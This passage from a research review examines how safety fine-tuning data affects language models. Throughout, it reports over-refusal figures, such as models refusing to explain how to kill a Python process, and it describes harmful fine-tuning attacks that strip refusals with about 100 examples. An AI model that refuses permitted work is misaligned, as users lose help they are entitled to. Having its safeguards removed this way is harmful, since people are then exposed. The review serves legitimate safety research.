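Kim and Kim tested the effect of the examples' content by adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every rationale. The share of harmless prompts answered fell from 71% to 44% for Llama, from 75% to 55% for Mistral, from 68% to 51% for Gemma and from 65% to 54% for Qwen. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, one of these models thanked the user and recommended a plumber, whereas without the added phrase it explained how to use epoxy putty.

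Varying the refusal statement helped less than removing it. With 15 different refusal statements in place of the usual ones, Llama answered 55% of the harmless prompts, Mistral 63% and Qwen 43%, all better than with standard responses but well below the results for rationales alone. Gemma didn't improve. The varied statements also made Mistral less safe, as it answered 10% of AdvBench's harmful requests instead of 1%.

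In a further experiment, Kim and Kim linked the apology to particular words. They made five versions of the safety set, one each for "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each version, only the responses to requests containing that version's word, about 51 of the 256, began with a refusal statement. They then tested every model on 50 harmless queries for each word. Llama answered 72% of the harmless "shoot" queries when the apology had accompanied "shoot" in training, compared with 88% to 90% under the other four versions. Across the four models and five words, the version that paired the apology with a word always had the lowest score on that word, with two ties.

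However, apologies that accompanied one word could also make Llama answer fewer queries for another. Llama answered 60% of the "money" queries after training on rationales alone, but only 42% when the apologies accompanied any of the other four words. Kim and Kim describe performance on the other words as comparable, which is true of most of Llama's results but not this one.

### What happens as the set grows

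More examples could still make over-refusal worse once the wording is fixed. Kim and Kim repeated the main experiment with safety sets of up to 2,048 examples. The table again shows the share of XSTest's harmless prompts answered.

| Model | Responses | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statement only | 48% | 32% | 24% | 16% |
| | Standard | 39% | 37% | 36% | 35% |
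| | Rationale only | 71% | 75% | 71% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | Statement only | 56% | 48% | 43% | 41% |
| | Standard | 49% | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| | Rationale only | 75% | 71% | 71% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Statement only | 50% | 40% | 42% | 40% |
| | Standard | 44% | 34% | 43% | 42% |
| | Rationale only | 68% | 68% | 60% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Statement only | 31% | 28% | 24% | 20% |
| | Standard | 37% | 39% | 36% | 34% |
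| | Rationale only | 65% | 66% | 55% | 54% |

Llama's over-refusal depended on the content of the safety examples, not only on their number. Eight times as many bare refusals cut the share of harmless prompts it answered from 48% to 16%, while eight times as many rationales changed that share by only one percentage point.

The other three models, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, lost 8, 11 and 7 points as the number of rationales grew. Each figure has a margin of error of about six points, but all three models also declined on OKTest, a second collection of borderline prompts, where Qwen fell from 76% to 58%. The number of examples therefore has some effect even when the responses contain no apology.

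The content of the examples affects over-refusal more than their number does. In all four models, training on 2,048 rationales produced less over-refusal than training on 256 standard responses, by 16 to 31 points. A developer who rewrote the responses as rationales could use eight times as many safety examples and still get a model that refused fewer harmless prompts.

Kim and Kim describe the rest of the set-up as identical, so the general data presumably stayed at 1,024 examples while the sweep raised the safety share of the mixture from 20% to 67%. The declines for Mistral, Gemma and Qwen could come from this growing share instead of the number of safety examples.

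The difference in shares may also explain why the two sweeps disagree. Bianchi and colleagues saw over-refusal rise all the way to 2,000 demonstrations, while Kim and Kim saw hardly any increase when the responses had the standard form. But Bianchi and colleagues' 2,000 demonstrations made up only 9% of the data, less than half the smallest share Kim and Kim tested. Much of the increase may therefore happen at shares below Kim and Kim's range, though their sweep can't confirm this because it has no run with zero demonstrations.

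### Explaining first and refusing afterwards

Si and colleagues added an explanation before the refusal statement. Using the 15 models and 200 safety demonstrations described earlier, they compared plain refusals with two kinds of explained refusal. In one, the pretrained model itself wrote a short description of what each request asked for. In the other, GPT-4 wrote the explanation, working from a sample response supplied by the researchers. That sample responds to a question about killing a neighbour's dog. It begins with the need to handle problem pets safely and legally and ends with the usual apology.

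The table averages their results over the 15 models.

| Safety responses | XSTest harmless prompts answered | OR-Bench harmless prompts answered | XSTest harmful prompts answered | MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 73.9% | 50.5% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Explanation by the model, then refusal | 84.7% | 60.5% | 4.7% | 5.9% |
| Explanation by GPT-4, then refusal | 90.7% | 65.1% | 4.2% | 3.7% |

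GPT-4's explanations reduced over-refusal for every model on both tests, with almost no change in harmful compliance. Kim and Kim obtained gains about as large by moving the refusal statement to the end, which gives the response a similar order. The two groups used different models, data and judging methods, so their agreement makes it less likely that either result is specific to one set-up.

Si and colleagues also varied how many of the 200 refusals used to train Llama 2 7B included an explanation, from none to all in steps of 10%. Over-refusal declined as the proportion rose, although the number of safety examples stayed the same. When none of the refusals included an explanation, the model refused to say how to kill a Python process. When half did, it advised against killing the process and suggested restarting the computer. When all did, it said the question was about programming and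 then answered it.

Telling a model to reason at test time is a less reliable substitute for training it to do so. When Si and colleagues told released chat models to explain each question before answering, Gemma 7B went from answering 52% of XSTest's harmless prompts to 68%, and Llama 2 7B from 84% to 94%. Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step" to prompts for the models they had fine-tuned, but it had little effect, and Llama trained on standard responses only went from 39% to 41%. The two studies used different instructions and models, but a model trained to apologise first may also do so regardless of the prompt.

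### Adding harmless prompts with helpful answers

Besides changing the refusals in a safety set, developers can add borderline prompts with answers, which roughly halved over-refusal in Li and colleagues' ablation. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 16,000 such prompts in 44 categories. A language model extracted people, places, objects and ideas from toxic prompts, and a second step turned them into requests that sounded dangerous but weren't. A prompt stayed in the dataset only if at least one of a pool of models refused it and another model judged it harmless.

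Each response distinguishes a safe reading of the prompt from an unsafe one, answers the safe reading in detail and explains the concerns about the unsafe one. Zhang and colleagues added 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general ones and fine-tuned five pretrained models. The general data evidently contained refusals too, because models trained on it alone already responded safely to at least 99% of AdvBench's requests.

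| Model and training data | SORRY-Bench, safe responses to harmful requests | OR-Bench, useful responses to harmless prompts | FalseReject test, useful responses to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, general data | 94.7% | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, with borderline examples | 95.6% | 64.7% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general data | 91.8% | 53.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with borderline examples | 94.7% | 77.5% | 99.2% |

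These models refused less after training on more examples about dangerous subjects. This contradicts the claim that more safety data leads to more over-refusal, unless "safety data" means only examples that end in a refusal. The gains of 20 and 24 points on OR-Bench are a better estimate of the benefit than the high scores on FalseReject, because the FalseReject test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts.

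Borderline examples also made reasoning models safer. After training on 12,000 general reasoning examples, Llama 3 8B responded safely to 17% of AdvBench's requests. Adding 1,300 borderline examples with written-out reasoning raised this to 100%, although the borderline prompts were meant to be harmless. Borderline examples alone did less for safety in Li and colleagues' ablation. The written reasoning and Zhang and colleagues' scoring method may each explain some of the difference.

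### Whether a partial answer counts

Zhang and colleagues sort responses into refusals, full answers and safe partial answers. A partial answer counts as a success on a harmful request because it avoids the harmful content, and on a harmless prompt because it offers some help. A model could therefore score 100% on both by giving the same kind of cautious partial answer to every prompt. The training answers have almost exactly this form, so the near-perfect scores may partly reflect the format of the answers rather than an ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

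Kim and Kim use the opposite rule for harmless prompts. Their judge counts a response as a refusal if it includes an apology, a disclaimer or an ethical caution, even when the requested information follows. Many of the answers that *FalseReject* trains models to give would count as refusals under this rule. The choice of rule can greatly affect scores. When Zhang and colleagues tested released models, counting safe partial answers as successes raised the scores of Microsoft's Phi-4 models by roughly 30 to 40 points.

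The strict rule probably enlarges Kim and Kim's main result. In one example, a model asked how to shoot a goal in football apologises for having no physical abilities and then gives shooting tips, which the judge counts as a refusal. A model trained to open with an apology will produce more such responses, so some of the gap between 39% and 71% may be answers that a user would find useful but irritating. A second judge, GPT-5.1, gave almost the same figures, 38% and 70%, but it followed the same rules.

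Kim and Kim compared several judges on the Llama model trained on rationales. The model answered 71% of XSTest's harmless prompts according to the strict judge, 74% according to human raters, 79% according to the WildGuard classifier and 81% according to a more lenient judge. Kim and Kim don't report the lenient scores for the model trained on standard responses, which would have shown how much of the gap between the two models depends on the strict rule.

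### How representative the prompts are

Measured over-refusal rates depend heavily on how researchers write or select the borderline prompts they use to provoke refusals. Zhang and colleagues tested the same models on several collections and found average refusal rates of 6% on OR-Bench, 12% on XSTest and 40% on their own prompts. None of these figures estimates how often ordinary users meet a needless refusal. Meta's Llama 2, for instance, wrongly refused a far smaller share of ordinary prompts than of borderline ones.

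Comparisons between two versions of a model on the same prompts are still valid, but the practical benefit could be much smaller than the improvement shown in the tables. XSTest may also favour changes that make a model less sensitive to single words, since many of its prompts use a violent verb in a harmless sense. A worried parent's long question about drugs might pose a different problem.

### The cost in safety

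Removing the refusal statement made the models slightly more likely to answer some harmful requests. With 256 examples, the four models answered an average of 4.5% of the requests in MaliciousInstruct after training on rationales, compared with 1.8% after training on standard responses. The rates were highest with 512 examples, when Mistral answered 12% and Gemma 11%. Training on rationales that named the requested act gave the best results on harmless prompts, but with 256 examples the models trained this way answered an average of 6% of the harmful requests.

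These differences are small and depend on the test. MaliciousInstruct has only 100 requests, so each percentage point is a single response. AdvBench showed no consistent difference between rationales and standard responses. When GPT-5.1 judged the same 256-example models on MaliciousInstruct, the averages fell to 1.0% and 0.5%. On four collections that include jailbreaks and other difficult requests, models trained on rationales complied about one percentage point less often on average than those trained on standard responses. Llama and Mistral complied most often on these collections when trained on bare refusal statements, answering 25% and 27% of the requests.

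More examples seem to reduce the drawback. With 2,048 examples, the average on MaliciousInstruct was 2.8% for rationales and 2.3% for standard responses, a difference of two responses in 400. Mistral, Gemma and Qwen also refused more harmless prompts at that size, so a developer using these models would still have to accept more of one kind of error to reduce the other.

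## Why so few examples have so large an effect

Training on 100 harmful examples broke models' refusals, and training on one short exchange about security checks restored them. Researchers have proposed several explanations for how so little training can have such a large effect. A model may already recognise harmful requests, so training only has to link those requests to a response. Refusal may depend on a few directions in the model's internal activity, which a small update can shift. Or training may mostly change the first words of a response, which then shape the rest. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions.

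### Refusing without seeing a harmful request

If a model learns to recognise harm during pretraining, developers should be able to train it to refuse without showing it any harmful requests. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) tests this with response tuning, which removes the requests from the training data and leaves only a marker that opens the assistant's turn and the response that follows.

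They combined 1,000 ordinary responses from Alpaca, Dolly or LIMA with up to 500 refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. For comparison, they also trained models on the same responses paired with their requests. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused, averaged over four test collections and the three sources of ordinary responses.

| Model | Responses only, no added refusals | Responses only, 500 refusals | Requests and responses, 500 refusals |
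|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 75% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 73% | 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 43% | 82% |

Gemma and Llama refused about three-quarters of the harmful requests, although the 500 refusals added to their training data came without any requests. The added refusals raised Gemma's refusal rate by 47 percentage points on harmful requests but by only 9 points on XSTest's harmless prompts. For Llama, the increases were 33 and 14 points. These differences show that the models had not simply learned to refuse everything more often.

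The refusals did, however, carry some information about what to refuse. Many specify what is being refused, such as help with "violent or harmful actions towards animals", so the training data still linked apologies to mentions of violence and crime. Including the requests also raised refusal rates in some cases. It nearly doubled Mistral's rate and, with Alpaca responses, doubled that of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 45% to 90%. Pretraining therefore seems to supply much of the ability to recognise harm, but the model also learns something from seeing requests paired with refusals.

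In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) propose that safety training teaches an otherwise unsafe model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it. They treat this choice as an implicit yes-or-no classification and suggest that a few components of the model are enough to establish it. The hypothesis is narrower than LIMA's, which concerns everything a model learns after pretraining. It would explain why a few hundred examples are enough, since learning to make a yes-or-no choice takes much less training than learning a new body of knowledge.

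The same idea can explain why refusals fail. Li and Kim's later paper, *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (2025), attributes the weakness of safety training to developers' assumption that models will learn this classification implicitly.

### Recognition that survives when refusals don't

A model could recognise harm and still comply, so several groups have tried to measure recognition and refusal separately. Each layer of a language model represents each token as a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared these vectors at the end of the user's request and after the template markers that follow it, just before the response begins. The vectors at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those after the markers clustered by whether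 the model refused.

These groupings did not always agree. The researchers also altered the vectors directly, in a task designed to tell the two signals apart. They found that pushing the vectors towards "harmful" had the opposite effect on the model's reply from pushing them towards "refuse". This is better evidence than the groupings alone, because it shows that the signals affect what the model writes.

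Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, studied how harmful fine-tuning affects a model's recognition of harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples, after which the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests. They then trained a simple classifier, or probe, on each model's vectors to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In the late layers, the probes scored above 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), nearly the same as before the harmful training.

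The models therefore still contained information that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, even though they had almost stopped refusing. This fits the view that fine-tuning overrides safety training without erasing it. Tian and colleagues point out that they trained a new probe for each version of the model, so the result doesn't show that the original safety mechanism survived. A probe might also rely on differences in vocabulary between the two sets of requests, which any competent language model would represent.

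Recognising harm in this way may not take much reasoning. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that switching off the parts of a model most important for reasoning made it worse at reasoning problems, but probes could still separate safe answers from unsafe ones. The researchers conclude that refusals do not depend on deep reasoning. But the safety classification was already much easier than the reasoning task, so it would probably have survived moderate damage anyway.

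Other work supports a weaker conclusion. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) concludes that superficial knowledge makes up a large part of what alignment training adds, but that reasoning and the use of context matter too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, accepts that some refusal behaviour is modular but rejects the inference that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

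### A direction for refusal

The explanation based on directions concerns how the model stores its tendency to refuse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's internal vectors over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The difference is a vector that points from "answer" towards "refuse". Removing this direction from a chat model's internal vectors mostly stopped it from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones.

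If one direction controls refusal, training on almost any refusal should make the model more likely to refuse, whatever the request was about, and training on harmful answers should make it less likely to. Gains in safety should also tend to come with over-refusal, since the direction doesn't distinguish between requests.

Later work has found more than one direction. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of vague requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each category had its own direction, though the directions for safety and content policy refusals were more alike. Steering the model along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful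 requests and refusing harmless ones. The study attributes this to a core of features that all the categories share, with other features affecting the style of the refusal.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that only a small share of individual neurons affected safety, and that these overlapped heavily with the neurons that affect helpfulness. Small updates could therefore have large effects on both safety and helpfulness.

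### Refusing for lack of knowledge

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) is the most recent test of a shared mechanism. It compares safety refusals with refusals a model gives because it can't know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One prompt in a set might ask for the phone number of somebody who doesn't exist, and another for the number of a real person whose privacy the model should protect. The other two are near-copies that the model should answer.

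For each of the two kinds of refusal, the researchers computed the average difference between the refused prompts and their answerable copies. They then compared the two resulting directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Across six models, the highest similarity at any layer was between 0.70 and 0.79. This is a strong match, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions normally have a similarity near 0.

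Probes trained to detect safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but probes trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal separated clearly only in the final layers. There, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two directions contrasted words about availability and uncertainty with words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first selects refusal and then the grounds for it.

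This helps explain why safety training needs so few examples. It relies partly on a general way of declining, which a model can also use for other reasons. This overlap suggests that safety training could also affect answers to factual questions. When Son and colleagues trained models on safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second, general ability and factual accuracy fell substantially. The reverse order largely avoided the problem.

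The researchers kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, which left out the ambiguous cases where over-refusal is most common. They also didn't vary the number of safety examples, so the link to small safety sets is an inference.

### The gradient of a single safety example

Zhang and colleagues, the group behind the one-example repair, looked for a similar pattern in the updates to a model's weights. The gradient of a training example gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. For one weight matrix, the gradient is a matrix G of the same size. Singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simple parts:

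$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part links one pattern in the matrix's input, v, to one direction in its output, u. The singular value σ is a non-negative number that measures how large the part is. The share of the gradient's "energy" in the k largest parts is

$$\text{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, whose weight matrices can have thousands of singular values, the largest 20 held 92% of the energy. The figure was 86% for Llama 2 7B, 94% for Mistral 7B and 95% for Qwen2.5 7B.

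These percentages are less striking than they look, because each token contributes only one part to a matrix's gradient, so a short text tends to give a concentrated gradient whatever it is about. Zhang and colleagues call safety gradients the most concentrated, but their table includes no other kind. A comparison with an equally short example about cooking would have shown whether refusals are special.

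They also tested whether different safety examples change the model in the same way. They compared the gradient of one example with the average gradient over their set of 256, using an overlap measure:

$$\phi = \frac{\lVert U_1^{\top} U_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(r_1, r_2)}$$

The r₁ columns of U₁ are the output directions of the single example's gradient, and the r₂ columns of U₂ are those of the average gradient. The numerator is the sum of the squared cosines between every direction in one set and every direction in the other. The overlap is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. For a general request to bypass security checks, the overlap was 0.85 for Llama 2, 0.88 for Llama 3.1, 0.91 for Mistral and 0.94 for Qwen.

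Such high overlaps would explain why one example can have the same effect as many, but their significance depends on how many directions each set contains. For random sets in a space of d dimensions, the expected overlap is the larger number of directions divided by d. With 20 directions each in 4,096 dimensions, that would be about 0.005. But if the average gradient's directions spanned nearly the whole space, any other set would overlap with them almost completely. The measure also ignores sign, so a gradient and its opposite would have an overlap of 1.

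More convincing evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who restored a damaged model's refusals by changing its weights directly along the 20 largest parts of the safety gradient. They also report that the main directions of the safety gradient are nearly opposite to those of the harmful gradient. Both results fit the idea that a small set of directions controls both the loss and the return of refusals.

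### What the convergence theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the number of training steps needed for the repair need not grow with the number of weights. The proof assumes that the loss curves sharply in only a few directions, where curvature is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. More precisely, it assumes that a matrix H bounds the curvature from above near the current weights. The largest eigenvalue of H is at most ℓ, and its effective rank, which is the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest, is at most r.

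The proof also assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which rules out places where the loss is still high but the gradient has almost vanished:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2 \ge \mu\,\big(L(\theta) - L^*\big)$$

Here L* is the lowest possible loss and μ is a positive constant. With a small enough step size, the number of steps needed to bring the loss within ε of its minimum is then

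$$t = O\left(r \cdot \frac{\ell}{\mu} \cdot \log\frac{L(\theta_0) - L^*}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

This formula doesn't include the number of weights, but r, ℓ and μ could all change with the size of the model. The researchers support the assumption about curvature with their singular values, but these describe the gradient, and a concentrated gradient doesn't guarantee concentrated curvature.

The guarantee is also too loose to explain a repair in ten updates. If r were 20, bringing the loss 100 times closer to its minimum would take about 92 steps even in the best case, where ℓ equals μ. The theorem also covers only the loss on the training example, so it could explain why a model quickly learns one refusal, but not why the model then refuses hundreds of other requests.

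### The first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. On the 330 harmful requests from Qi's earlier benchmark, Llama 2 7B chat began 96% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then gave the pretrained version of the model, which has had no safety training, the opening "I apologize, but I cannot" to continue, and its harmful-compliance rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the pretrained Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

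Pretraining has already taught these models how a refusal usually continues, so safety training only has to make them begin one. The mathematics of the loss allows this shortcut. The probability of a harmful answer with tokens h₁, h₂ and so on is a product:

$$p(h \mid u) = p(h_1 \mid u)\; p(h_2, h_3, \ldots \mid u, h_1)$$

Training can make the whole product tiny by lowering only the first factor. The model would then be just as likely as before to continue a harmful answer once it had started one.

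Chat models seem to rely on this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared the chat and pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma on harmful answers and found that their predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later. Harmful fine-tuning also changed predictions most for the early tokens. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples raised its harmful-compliance rate from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

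If the opening of a response matters this much, limiting changes to it should preserve refusals. The researchers tested this by adding a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to those of the original model and constrained later tokens much less.

| Harmful training set | Llama 2, ordinary fine-tuning | Llama 2, opening protected | Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning | Gemma, opening protected |
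|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedient-agent examples | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |

The low rates with the penalty are good evidence that, for these two models, most of the damage comes from changes to the opening words. The models could still learn most new tasks with the penalty. Llama scored 98.5 on database queries, compared with 99.1 without the penalty, though its accuracy on school mathematics was about four points lower.

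Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on ordinary instructions and 256 examples in which the response starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When its response already contained the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 51.5% of the time before this training and 2.9% of the time afterwards. The curriculum of Kumar and colleagues also affected later tokens. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe response, it lowered the log-probability by an average of 9.0 per token, about 2.7 times as much as ordinary DPO.

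A model can also begin with a refusal and then comply. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter coding model on harmful examples and tested it on 110 harmful requests. For 32 of these, the model assigned a probability above 0.9 to opening with a refusal, but it still produced harmful content for 22 of those. Harmful fine-tuning had apparently weakened the usual link between an opening refusal and the text that follows it.

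The model may still be able to detect the problem at that point. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of harmfulness become clearer as a harmful response gets longer, although they appear mainly when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Li, who worked on the superficial safety hypothesis, argued in a North Carolina State University press release that models need ways to re-evaluate their choice throughout a response.

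The focus on opening words explains how a small change can have a large effect, but not why the model refuses mainly harmful requests. The model still needs some way to recognise harm.

### A toy model

A small formula can show how these explanations fit together. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience. Suppose the model refuses a request with probability

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma(b + w h)$$

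where h is how harmful the request appears to the model, b is a general tendency to refuse, and w is how strongly apparent harm affects the decision. Let h be 2 for harmful requests, 1 for borderline prompts and −3 for ordinary requests.

| Setting | b | w | Harmful requests refused | Borderline prompts refused | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | −4 | 1 | 12% | 5% | 0.1% |
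| Only b raised | 1 | 1 | 95% | 88% | 12% |
| Only w raised | −4 | 3 | 88% | 27% | about 0% |
| Harmful and ordinary requests handled well | −1 | 2 | 95% | 73% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests and borderline prompts handled well | −9 | 6 | 95% | 5% | about 0% |

Raising b reproduces several of the experimental results. Every safety demonstration pushes b up, whatever its topic, so a few can be enough to make the model refuse most harmful requests. The higher b also makes it refuse 88% of borderline prompts. Harmful examples lower b again, and if b returns to −4, the model refuses only 12% of harmful requests. Because h hasn't changed, the model still recognises harm as well as before, and a few safety examples can restore the refusals by raising b.

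Safety demonstrations alone don't determine how much of the change should go into w. They all have an h of 2, so their refusal rate depends only on the sum b + 2w. A sum of 3 gives a refusal rate of 95% whether b is 1 and w is 1, or b is −9 and w is 6. Ordinary instructions rule out some of these combinations, but the one in the fourth row of the table fits them and still gives a 73% refusal rate on borderline prompts. Only borderline prompts with helpful answers raise w to 6. This would explain why a few hundred well-chosen harmless prompts can reduce over-refusal more than thousands of general instructions.

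The toy model doesn't explain why training should change b more than w. A gradient step on a harmful request with an h of 2 would change w twice as much as b. Starting from the first row, training on harmful requests alone would reach a refusal rate of 95% with b at −3 and w at 3, and the model would then refuse 50% of borderline prompts. The idea that b moves most easily comes from the evidence about shared directions and opening words.

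A higher b should also make the model refuse every kind of harmful request more often, but Liang and colleagues found that training on requests in one disguise often left a model complying with requests in another. The toy model can explain this only if each disguise has its own h or b, and with enough separate values it could fit almost any result.

The formula also leaves out the text of the response. Training on rationales without refusal statements reduced over-refusal even though the requests stayed the same, and a formula that depends only on the request can't explain that. It can't describe a model that starts to refuse and then complies either, because it treats refusal as a single decision made before the first word.

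## Whether a larger safety set makes refusals harder to undo

A few hundred safety examples can teach a model to refuse most harmful requests, and a similar or smaller number of harmful examples can remove those refusals. If the safety examples mostly raise the model's general tendency to refuse, it makes sense that a few harmful ones can lower it again. One might infer from these results that refusals are fragile because developers taught them with so little data, and that more data should make them last.

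Both premises have good support, but the evidence for them comes from different models. Bianchi and colleagues taught refusals to a model with no earlier safety training. Qi and colleagues removed refusals from Llama 2 chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose developers had used far more safety data. Refusals learned from large safety sets can also be fragile. Meta had about 100,000 safety examples available when it developed Llama 2, yet training on ten harmful examples made the 7-billion-parameter chat model answer half of all harmful requests.

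The size of the safety set could still matter, since a model trained on only 300 safety examples might have stopped refusing after three harmful ones. Another possible explanation is that refusals are easy both to teach and to remove because a small update only has to connect or disconnect abilities the model already has from pretraining.

### Experiments that vary the safety training

The simplest test compares some safety training with none. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, reports an experiment that used BeaverTails to train a model for safety, then fine-tuned it and a model without that training on a sentiment task mixed with harmful examples. The safety-trained model was only slightly more resistant, and a large enough share of harmful examples removed that advantage.

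In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe responses from BeaverTails, then trained each model on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe data started out safer but lost their safety faster before the decline slowed, and the researchers report that these models ended up less safe. A parallel experiment with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern.

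Ji and colleagues call this "rebound", and they explain it with a theory in which fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour. They treat a model as a compressed version of all its training data and compare the datasets to springs joined end to end:

$$F \propto |D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{D_i}\big)$$

|Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, and the second factor is how much further training changes the divergence between the model's outputs and that dataset. The force F is the same for every spring, so a large dataset acts like a stiff spring and barely stretches. Suppose a model's pretraining text has 2 trillion tokens and its safety set has 1,000 examples of 200 tokens each. The pretraining data is 10 million times larger, and with 10,000 safety examples it would still be a million times larger. On this theory, further training would undo the effect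 of any realistic safety set long before it undid the effect of the pretraining data.

Taken alone, though, the formula implies that a larger safety set makes refusals harder to undo, because a set ten times the size should shift only a tenth as much under the same force. The experiment suggests the opposite. The theorem behind the formula also describes a model trained on all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another.

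The faster fall is weaker evidence of fragility than it seems, because the models started from different levels of safety. If every 100 unsafe examples halved a model's distance from a floor on the safety score, the first 100 would take 40 points from a model that started 80 points above the floor and 20 points from one that started 40 above it, even though the two were equally fragile. This wouldn't explain why the models with more safe data finished lower, which is the more interesting result. But the safety scores are average harmfulness ratings from a model, not refusal rates, and the smallest safety set already had 1,000 examples.

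Later work did not find a general return to pretraining behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models trained further on a mixture of multiple-choice questions and Python code, over a substantial number of tokens, did not revert to the level of alignment they had at the end of pretraining. The researchers had expected them to revert, based on the theory. The further training was harmless, however, so this result doesn't contradict rebound under harmful training.

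### Changing the responses instead of the number

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that refusals are easy to forget because developers teach so many of them as stock phrases. In its tests, models learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, within roughly 100 steps. The two also produced gradient norms of 59 and 54, compared with 7 for responses written to suit each request. These norms come from a single batch of four prompts, so they are weak evidence for the explanation.

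The researchers then trained models on three kinds of safety response, followed by ordinary fine-tuning. Their "natural" responses came from a model instructed to analyse how and why each request was harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses to AdvBench requests before and after the ordinary fine-tuning.

| Source of the safety data | Fixed refusals | Dataset's original responses | Natural responses |
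|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| SORRY-Bench | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| BeaverTails | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Models trained on natural responses finished safest each time, but they also started safest. With Do-Not-Answer, their harmful rate rose by 30 points, compared with 26 points for models trained on fixed refusals. The "delay" variant, also trained on Do-Not-Answer, allows a fairer comparison because its two models started with almost equal harmful rates. The rate rose from 31.0% to 71.3% with fixed refusals and from 30.6% to 59.0% with natural responses. The wording of the responses therefore seems to affect how well safety lasts, but even the better model's harmful rate rose by 28 points.

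Zhang and colleagues also say that adding safety examples during fine-tuning does not reliably preserve safety when training continues. The table compares kinds of response, not amounts of data, so it can't show whether the effect of a larger set of any one kind would last longer.

### Safety data in pretraining

Developers can also introduce safety data much earlier, and in far larger amounts, during pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), models built this way still had a low rate of successful attacks after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a harmless set of school mathematics problems. Pretraining on only the safest text gave worse results than pretraining on all the text, probably because the model had too little exposure to unsafe material. Adding reworded unsafe text, refusals and moral education data helped.

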